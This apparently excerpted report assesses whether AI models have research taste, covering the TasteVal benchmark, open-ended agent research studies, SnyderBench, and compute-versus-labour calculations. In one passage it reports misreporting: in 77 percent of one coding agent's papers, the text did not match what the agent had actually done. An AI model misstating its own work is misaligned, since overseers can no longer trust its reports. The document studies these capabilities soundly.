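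An adviser whose judgement could settle four of the eight decisions without a test would cut this wait to 40 days and the number of runs to 20. Skipping runs also helps in Jaffe and Sherburn's single-chip test, because its experiments run one after another. Reliable small experiments shorten the wait too, since a small model usually finishes training much sooner on the same chips.

Trammell describes a second limit, which is how well researchers can coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, share results and combine what they find. He calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, research effort is limited either by these tools or by the supply of researchers and other inputs, whichever is scarcer. If a company goes from 1,000 AI researchers to a million but can coordinate only 10,000, its research effort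 grows tenfold instead of a thousandfold. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records, but he expects some limit to remain.

The effect of automating research with AI then depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, the usual forecasts of explosive progress still hold. If they improve more slowly, but faster than the technology as a whole, explosive progress still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not estimate which case is most likely, and he says researchers have barely studied the question.

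These cases are about adding researchers. He names better research taste as a separate way AI could speed up progress, so a limit on how many copies can work together would not by itself limit how much one excellent adviser could help. People would still have to wait for experiments when they needed to test the advice.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as how to train NanoGPT, a very small language model, more efficiently. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate work. It would show less about waiting time, because a NanoGPT run can finish in minutes and agents could fit hundreds of rounds into a few days.

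## Measuring how well AI models choose experiments

Researchers have to decide which ideas to test, whether they use small models or large ones. Better choices would let them learn more from the same chips, but AI models can help in this way only if they choose better than the people who do so now. Until recently, forecasters had to guess whether models could do this, because the available tests didn't measure it.

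Tests that give an AI a whole research task and score the result can't separate the quality of its choices from the quality of its code. Most tests of judgement alone use research that people have already finished. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used the speed at which papers gather citations as a stand-in for their quality, and leading models predicted that speed badly. But citations can also come from a fashionable topic or a famous laboratory. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model does well by agreeing with those researchers, whether or not the preferred experiment would have worked.

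In TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research released in October 2026, a model proposes experiments whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The model's score depends on the results of running them.

### A researcher that cannot write code

The model under test acts as the researcher. It can read the task and the training data, search the web and keep notes, but it can only describe experiments, not run them. A separate coder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, runs them on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the measurements. The coder is not told whether it is working for a person or a model.

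While an experiment runs, the researcher can watch the training curves, ask another AI about the coder's progress, or cancel the experiment. Afterwards, it can check its progress using the result's score on validation data. The final score comes from separate test data that the researcher never sees.

The coder could contribute its own research ideas, so Jaffe and Sherburn forbid it to fill in significant gaps, explain results or suggest what to try next. If a description leaves out something important, the coder must mark the experiment as failed. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate code, and another checks the coder's reports for research advice and test scores.

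The eight tasks include choosing training text, training language models from scratch, fine-tuning existing ones and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published one unused task. In that task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages.

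All nine languages count equally, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to judge whether that would do more good than harm, and how strictly to filter out spam and navigation menus. A run allows only 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time, so the researcher also has to choose which of these questions to test.

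For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same coder under the same limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best expert attempt with the average of a model's six attempts, so the expert baseline was higher than a typical expert's performance.

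### From scores to chip time

The compute multiplier is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a score, divided by the chip time a model needs to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. If a model uses all 40 hours and finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

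This comparison works badly for models far from the expert's level. If a model never matches the expert's first submission, its multiplier can't show how far below that submission the model falls. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then convert the result into multiples of the expert baseline.

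The evaluation covered 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and the table shows a selection of them. In the last column, a deliberately crude submission would score 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
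| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt in less than half the chip time and is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt the same task out of the eight. Leaving that task out for everyone, including the experts, barely changes their multipliers.

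The intervals are wide mostly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend across models more than any single model's figure. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the best models now match or exceed good human experts on this kind of task, but the estimate that they are 2.3 times as good is much less certain.

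The models were also far cheaper. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, whose time Jaffe and Sherburn valued at $119 an hour. They suggest that the models might do considerably better on the same budget as a human expert.

The experts may have been handicapped by having to learn how to write for the coder. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, mostly for vagueness, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69 percent between the first and last ten chip-hours. But rejections used no chip time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not see them as clear evidence that the experts underperformed.

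### Why chip time and final scores give different trends

The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, and has since doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The best-fitting date for the change is 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. But final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no statistically significant change of pace. Both trends come from the same runs, so they may seem contradictory.

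Both can be true because results improve quickly at the start of a run and slowly towards the end. Suppose the best expert's score rises as follows. The last column gives the compute multiplier of a model that finishes its full 40 hours with that score.

| Expert's chip time | Expert's score | Multiplier of a model that finishes with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10 hours | 0.70 | 0.25 |
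| 20 hours | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 1 |

In this example, a model's final score must be 40 percent higher to double its multiplier from 0.125 to 0.25, but only 18 percent higher to go from 0.5 to 1. The multiplier's growth therefore accelerates even if final scores grow at a steady rate. If scores double every 14.6 months, the multiplier takes about seven months to rise from 0.125 to 0.25, about four more to reach 0.5, and about three and a half more to reach 1.

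The numbers are invented, but the measured results follow a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 finished with 70 percent of the expert's score and a multiplier of only 0.28. For models above the expert's level, the multiplier depends on how early they pass the expert's final score, and a slightly better model may pass it many hours sooner. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose 2.7-fold while the final score rose 13 percent.

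If this explanation is right, final scores should grow faster when runs are shorter, because the curves are steeper early on. Jaffe and Sherburn checked how the results would change if every run had stopped early. The doubling time for final scores fell from 14.6 months to 11.6 with a limit of 10 hours, and to 10.5 with a limit of 5 hours. The multiplier's recent doubling time lengthened. Both changes fit the explanation, although these figures are very uncertain.

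For a team short of chips, the time saved matters more than the final score, so the multiplier is the more useful measure. But the multiplier's sudden acceleration is weaker evidence that the models' judgement suddenly improved, because some of it probably reflects the point on the expert's curve that the models had reached by late 2025. The scores don't prove that judgement improved at a constant rate either. The strongest sign of a break in their trend falls on the same date, and a steady trend would produce a sign that strong 12 percent of the time.

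Jaffe and Sherburn still found an acceleration after dropping the two newest models. The typical doubling time was about 3.0 months, and a break in the trend appeared in 82 percent of their resamplings of the data. When they changed the method in several other ways, the typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. However, all of the faster growth comes from less than ten months of releases.

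### What the best models do well and badly

Newer models make better use of the later part of a run. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs improved their best submission's test score after the first 30 chip-hours, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one approach that worked and then spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings.

Even strong models are worse than experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best human experts measured random variation first, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts cancelled 5.4 experiments per run and Fable 5.1 only 0.6, usually because of bugs. So the models rarely save compute by stopping an experiment once its result is clear,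 which is one of the savings Forethought's interviewees described.

These habits may do little harm in TasteVal because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, low-noise scoring. They could do much more harm at a company with noisier measurements. But measuring random variation and stopping hopeless runs are fairly simple, and models might learn to do both through instructions or training.

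More thinking seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.97 at the medium one, and did better still at the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It searched the literature more widely, and it often predicted numerical results and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. With this extra thinking it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent.

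The published costs imply that the extra thinking added very roughly $140 a run. Getting the same gain from 38 percent more chip time would have cost only $38, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, so chips are the cheaper option for experiments this small. But an experiment on a large model can cost thousands of times as much, and thinking about it need not cost much more. If the gain is real and carries over to larger experiments, extra reasoning should therefore pay off best where experiments are most expensive.

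### Judgement without access to the code

Keeping the researcher away from the code might make it perform worse, since it can't inspect the logs or notice a strange result during a run. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both the research and the coding. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it did both and 0.84 when it directed a separate coder, a ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67.

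When the model worked alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. Fees were about half as high, $101 a run compared with $190, because no other models had to pass descriptions and reports back and forth.

The comparison gives no evidence that a model has to run experiments itself to choose them well, which matters for an advisory model. However, the separate coder used a lower reasoning setting than the combined model, and the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable loss from separation. TasteVal also sends the model's instructions straight to the coder, while a human team would take longer to carry them out and might reject some.

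### Hiding the score

Researchers rarely get a reliable score after every attempt. They often have to choose their own measure of progress, which may be misleading. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated these conditions in four tasks by removing the validation data, the validation scores and the scoring program. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how the coder calculated it.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden | Share of multiplier kept |
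|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |

Hiding the score roughly halved both models' multipliers. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the intervals for the share of the multiplier each model kept run from 19 to 104 percent for Opus 5.0 and from 13 to 110 percent for Opus 4.5.

In nearly every run, the models built their own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data might look like and searched for similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a good measure of progress is part of research taste, and Opus 5.0 seems to do it better, although both models lost a similar share of their multiplier.

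No human expert attempted these versions. The experts who set the baseline could see their scores, and they might also have lost half their efficiency if the scores had been hidden. The 0.54 is therefore a lower limit on how well Opus 5.0 would compare with experts under equal conditions. It doesn't show that models depend on a visible score more than people do.

### Predicting an experiment's result

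Someone who can reliably predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Hugging Face's staff doubt that anyone can do this well for language model experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill directly on experiments that models and human experts had proposed in the main runs.

The test used 1,173 experiments selected from 120 runs across four tasks. For each experiment, a model received the task, the experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run, and had to predict the new experiment's validation score.

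Different tasks use different scoring scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Suppose those scores were 0.50, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.58. The changes were 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, an average of 0.04. If a model predicts 0.58 for the next experiment and the result is 0.60, its scaled error is 0.02/0.04, or 0.5. They capped each scaled error at 2 to limit the effect of wild guesses.

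Using the run's last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608, and using its best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because two runs of the same experiment can score differently. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum error at 0.211 by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The true minimum is probably somewhat higher, because the coder can also implement the same description in slightly different ways.

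The best models have an error of about 0.41, which closes about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this minimum. They can predict a good deal, but far from enough to replace the experiments. Their error has been falling by about 0.05 a year. If the fitted trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

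This is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months, so better prediction of scores is unlikely to explain most of the recent gains. Models may have improved more at proposing good experiments or building on results. A researcher choosing between two experiments also doesn't need an exact forecast, only to know which will probably do better, and Jaffe and Sherburn's measure does not test that directly.

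Researchers presumably ran most of these experiments because they were unsure of the results, so few would have obvious outcomes, which makes the test harder. But the models could see at least two earlier scores from the same run, which makes it easier because they knew roughly what range to expect. Predicting the first result in an unfamiliar area would be harder, as would predicting whether a small-scale result will hold in a much larger model, which no experiment on one chip can settle.

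### Taste, or skill at improving a number

The day-to-day goal in every TasteVal task is to improve a number the researcher can see. A sceptic can therefore object that the test measures how well models optimise a metric and is weak evidence of their research taste. Zvi Mowshowitz hints at this in *AI #189* when he describes AIs as good at the type of research taste we can measure.

In his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the model that came first, draws a stronger conclusion from the results. He treats them as a sign that AI systems are acquiring the creative intuitions that researchers associate with good taste. The results also contributed to his decision to move his forecast for AI that can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027.

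The submissions themselves provide little evidence to justify the word "creative". Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 official submissions (30 from each of 18 models) by how much they differed from published methods.

- **Tuned:** the submission follows an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** it combines published components in a way that nobody has published, but leaves each essentially unchanged.
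- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one published component.
- **Invented:** at least one structural component does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as Invented. The most original ideas in good runs might have been dropped before submission, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had about 1,600 experiments from the top tenth of runs classified, including failed and rejected ones. None of those counted as Invented either. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with multipliers below 0.5 and Composed in runs with higher multipliers. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, and no earlier model produced more than one in 30.

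But the human experts didn't invent any new methods either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were Tuned, 72 percent Composed and 8 percent Modified. Perhaps invention isn't worth the risk when a researcher has 40 chip-hours to raise a score. Neither the models nor the experts needed to invent anything to do well here, so the absence of new methods doesn't show that models are less inventive than people.

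The objection about metrics also applies to the people whose work the test is meant to represent. A team that has to choose ten changes to a training recipe from a list of fifty is also trying to lower a loss, mostly by combining known methods. The models had no more chip time than the experts, so they could not try everything. Choosing what to try under that limit is experimental taste by the definition used so far. The objection is much stronger for research in which nobody has agreed on what to measure, and for problem choice, which the test leaves out, as NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) notes.

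Jaffe and Sherburn expect some features of the test to make models look better than they would in a leading AI company. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, nobody has to coordinate with other researchers, and one chip is enough. They rated the tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's earlier tasks, but warn that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

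Because TasteVal's experiments are small, it doesn't test whether a researcher can judge if a gain on one chip would survive in a model that needs thousands of chips. That skill mattered in the history of large models. The SmolLM3 team's early results with Muon would have counted as a success in such a test.

Other factors probably make models look worse. Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to bring out each model's best performance, and developers may not yet train models specifically to choose experiments. The test also gives no credit for using many chips at once. Large companies run many experiments in parallel, and AI may be better than people at keeping track of them. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI's advantage in parallel research is likely to grow even faster than the advantage they measured.

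Outsiders can't easily check any of this while the tasks remain secret. Three of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, also supported the design of the test, which produces the kind of number their model uses. Their involvement helped make the measurement useful to forecasters, but it also means the test and the forecast share some assumptions, above all that good judgement acts as a multiplier on compute. A separate team with its own tasks, and with experts who also face hidden scores, would provide a much stronger check than more runs on these eight tasks.

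## Whether AI models can choose problems and judge open-ended results

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every researcher a fixed problem and an agreed way to score the answer. People who think taste is scarce care at least as much about deciding which question should get the compute and what would count as an answer. So far, AI models have done much worse at these decisions than at raising a score, though the tests are few and some are hard to interpret.

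### Tuning a small model

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, had an AI agent improve the training code of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, the changes cut a somewhat larger model's training time by about 11 percent. *Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In one session, the agent found that part of the network lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission that skilled people had missed while maintaining the code for months.

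Only about 3 percent of the experiments led to a useful change. That rate would be very poor for a team with enough chips for only ten tests, but these tests took about four minutes each if they ran one after another, and the agent could tell immediately from a score which changes to keep. It therefore needed little taste. The same approach would take far more compute with larger models. At the 233 GPU-hours that *LinMix* lists for a model with 1 billion parameters, 700 runs would take about 163,000 GPU-hours.

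Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists. He also says, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, that researchers at the major companies trust their own intuition too much. But he doesn't expect the gains from automation to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a similar test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude has to make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

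Agents can also come up with their own hypotheses if people supply the problem and a way to score the results. Anthropic had a group of agents study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the score overstated how well the agents had solved the underlying problem.

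### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. The tasks were the main research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 to pay for the model's reasoning and separate credit for renting chips. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

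One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when changes in incoming data make a model for tabular data less accurate, without raising the alarm over harmless changes. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's paper on personality scored 2 and its paper on detection scored 1, and both scores mean rejection.

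The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

But the agents gave up on those ideas too quickly. The one working on detection considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, relying on small experiments and artificial changes to the data. With more than 100 hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that the detector it was looking for could not exist. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail. The agent working on personality had set aside 42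 hours to explore methods, but it settled on one after five hours because a quick test looked encouraging, and ignored the others it had planned to try.

The agents also handled criticism badly. They could ask a separate AI reviewer to read their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed the serious ones in with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. Its reviews are therefore only weak evidence that AI models can recognise good research better than they can produce it.

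Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best human experts in TasteVal. It can apparently direct experiments well when the problem and the score are fixed, but still do badly when it has to decide what counts as success. The two tests also differ in other ways, including how long the work lasted and who wrote the code.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the work and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agent also had to submit a paper even if it had found nothing worth publishing. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who started the project, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. The full study says that some of its core team consider runaway self-improvement unlikely. To reduce the effect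 of their views, they included collaborators who disagreed with them and released the reviews and much of the underlying material.

The models have also improved since then. Kirgis and colleagues could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research. Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in TasteVal, but nobody has yet shown whether the models' open-ended research has improved as much.

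### Whether the agents needed more compute

The agent on the personality project used just over a third of its reasoning budget, and the agent on the detection project used about 40 percent. Neither used all its computational resources, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after the AI reviewer had rejected it again. Compute therefore did not limit these two projects. The human reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, and much less to the number of experiments.

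After the planned five days, both agents had submitted drafts that they themselves rated as weak, along with a list of what they would do next, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day. The agent working on personality spent nine hours on three chips testing a new method, which failed. In earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and the writing were much worse. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more reasoning might help but more time or chips would not.

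A good researcher might not have had compute to spare. The original authors used far more chip time, and a better agent would probably have found uses for its remaining budget. The result therefore suggests that today's agents lack taste, but it is weak evidence about whether the experts at a leading company are short of chips.

In a repeat of the detection project, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out different hypotheses and had little left when it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues think this partly explains why its experiments were too small. More money might have helped, but so might saving enough for the decisive experiment.

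In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to test directly whether limited compute was holding agents back. They had three commercial coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code) each write three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, for a total of 117. The agents received only the name of a field and some general guidance, so they had to choose their own problems.

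None of the papers was good enough for a leading conference, although some looked convincing. An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave human papers an average of 5.34 if ICLR had rejected them and 5.59 if ICLR had accepted them. Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 when other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. About half of the 117 papers had too little experimental evidence. In 77 percent of Kimi Code's papers, the text did not match what the agent had actually done, compared with 5 percent of Codex's.

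Zhang and colleagues then repeated the eight fields that need graphics chips, using Codex and a faster Nvidia H100 in place of the original A6000. The average review score fell from about 4.5 to 4.26. They conclude that the bottleneck was the agent's ability to design experiments rather than compute.

The conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The score rose in three fields, stayed the same in one and fell in four, so the overall drop may be due to chance. The scores came from AI reviewers that disagreed widely, with one giving an average of 2.89 and another 5.69. It is also unclear how much extra compute Codex had, because the paper mentions one H100 in one place and eight in others, and describes the budget only as matching the earlier runs.

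Codex was also probably the wrong agent to test. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, so it had the least use for faster chips. In the main trial, 56 percent of papers in fields that need graphics chips had too little experimental evidence, compared with 40 percent in other fields. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the broader experiments expected in those fields, but a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern. Their test does show that one agent did not produce better papers when given better hardware, which is consistent with the unspent budgets.

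### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has compared Claude with its own researchers on a smaller decision: what to do next in an investigation. It selected 129 moments from real work sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. The researchers were working on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw the session up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

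Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026, or about 17 more cases out of 129. The models faced the same situations, so the comparison is more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether Claude or a person has better judgement.

This is Anthropic's own measure, with its own model as the judge, and the selection strongly favours Claude because it includes only cases where the researcher's choice looked poor in hindsight. Even so, in more than a third of cases Mythos Preview failed to beat that choice. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

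If that 20 percent holds for Mythos Preview, more than two thirds of the researchers' choices would have to be of the poor kind for its suggestions to be better overall. That seems unlikely for skilled people. The suggestions could still help researchers who can tell when their own plan is weak, but the test did not measure that ability.

Deciding how to investigate a crash is also closer to experimental taste than to problem choice. Anthropic says Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers at automated AI research and development, and said METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

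### Choosing the question

The clearest evidence on problem choice comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) introduced SnyderBench, a test in which 19 models proposed studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI models and doctoral students compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important.

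GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Since January 2026, almost all the leading models have produced designs that the graders preferred to his. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, events that happen to affect some people or places and not others, much as the treatment in a randomised trial does. But the graders still found most of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

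The comparison put the models at a disadvantage on research questions, because Snyder's came from the best-known work of a long career. It favored them on study designs, because some of Snyder's were decades old and all of them had to work with data he could get, whereas nobody carried out the studies the models proposed.

Hall and Myers also wonder whether it is meaningful to measure the quality of a political science question. Their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts disagree this much, a model has no clear target to learn from, and its low marks may partly reflect the graders' personal preferences.

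Experts in AI safety seem to agree more. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Anthropic reports an estimated human agreement of 77 percent and says its Fable 5 model chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. So at least in this field, disagreement among experts does not fully explain the model's poor result. But the proposals include methods as well as questions, so the test doesn't isolate problem choice.

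*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This is nearly the reverse of the SnyderBench result, in which the models were better at methods than at questions.

The two results need not conflict. Snyder's graders judged whether a design was convincing, while *IdeaTaste* measures how closely a proposal resembles later papers. A sound method that nobody used would do well with the graders and badly in *IdeaTaste*. A broad direction is also easier to match, since many papers share it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) finds that agents often fail to reproduce the key decisions behind 152 papers that ICLR selected for talks. It has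 the same limitation, because an agent that found a better route to the same result would also count as a failure.

### How much progress depends on choosing problems

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never learned to choose problems well. It says that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most of the work in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could set the direction while AI did the rest. In this account, which is close to the view that compute is scarce, progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast.

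Rare ideas can still account for much of the total gain. The Transformer, for example, accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, which makes choosing among those ideas more valuable.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains where success is easy to check, such as making existing AI systems faster and more efficient, but doubt that these gains would lead to explosive progress more broadly. However, forecasts of a software intelligence explosion are largely about efficiency, which researchers can measure from a model's loss. AI could therefore speed up this kind of progress considerably while people still chose the problems, although it is uncertain how long the easy improvements would last. Lower loss is useful only if it leads to the abilities people want, and someone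 has to decide what those are and how to test for them.

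## How much a model that only gives advice could speed up research

An advisory model can't add chips, but some advice helps researchers get more out of the chips they have, and that advice is more valuable when compute is the scarce input. The model's value therefore depends on what its advice saves, as well as on which input is scarce.

### Three places for taste in the equation

Advice can enter the equation for the pace of research in three ways. Reading the literature, explaining an odd result and drafting the next plan saves researchers some work but no chip time, so this advice multiplies labour. Suggesting a smaller test mainly saves chip time, so it multiplies compute. Suggesting a better experiment in place of a useless one saves both researchers' time and chip time, so it multiplies both labour and compute.

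The following figures are an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. They take the side of people who think compute is scarce and give compute a weight of a = 0.8, four times that of labour. The value of ρ is −0.2, the lower end of the range that Davidson considers most likely in his note for Forethought. The adviser has the multiplier of 2.3 that Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Opus 5.5. Since 2.3^(−0.2) is 0.8466, research output compared with today's is:

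advice multiplies labour: [0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8466]^(−5) = 1.17

advice multiplies compute: [0.8 × 0.8466 + 0.2]^(−5) = 1.92

advice multiplies both: 2.3

The same adviser could therefore speed up research by 17 percent or by 130 percent, and the gap grows as the adviser improves. With unlimited taste, advice that multiplies labour can raise output to at most 0.8^(−5), or about 3 times today's level. Advice that multiplies compute can raise it to at most 0.2^(−5), or 3,125 times, and the equation sets no limit for advice that multiplies both. No adviser could get near 3,125 times, because it can't choose anything better than the best experiment available. People's time would become the main limit only after advice had stretched compute about 1,000-fold.

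For a multiplier of this size, the value of ρ hardly matters, and the weight *a* matters much more. Advice that multiplies labour gives 1.16 at ρ = −0.4 and 1.18 at ρ = 0. Advice that multiplies compute gives 1.90 at ρ = −0.4 and 1.95 at ρ = 0.

| Weight of compute (a) | Advice multiplies labour | Advice multiplies compute | Advice multiplies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.71 | 1.31 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 2.3 |
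| 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.92 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.3 |

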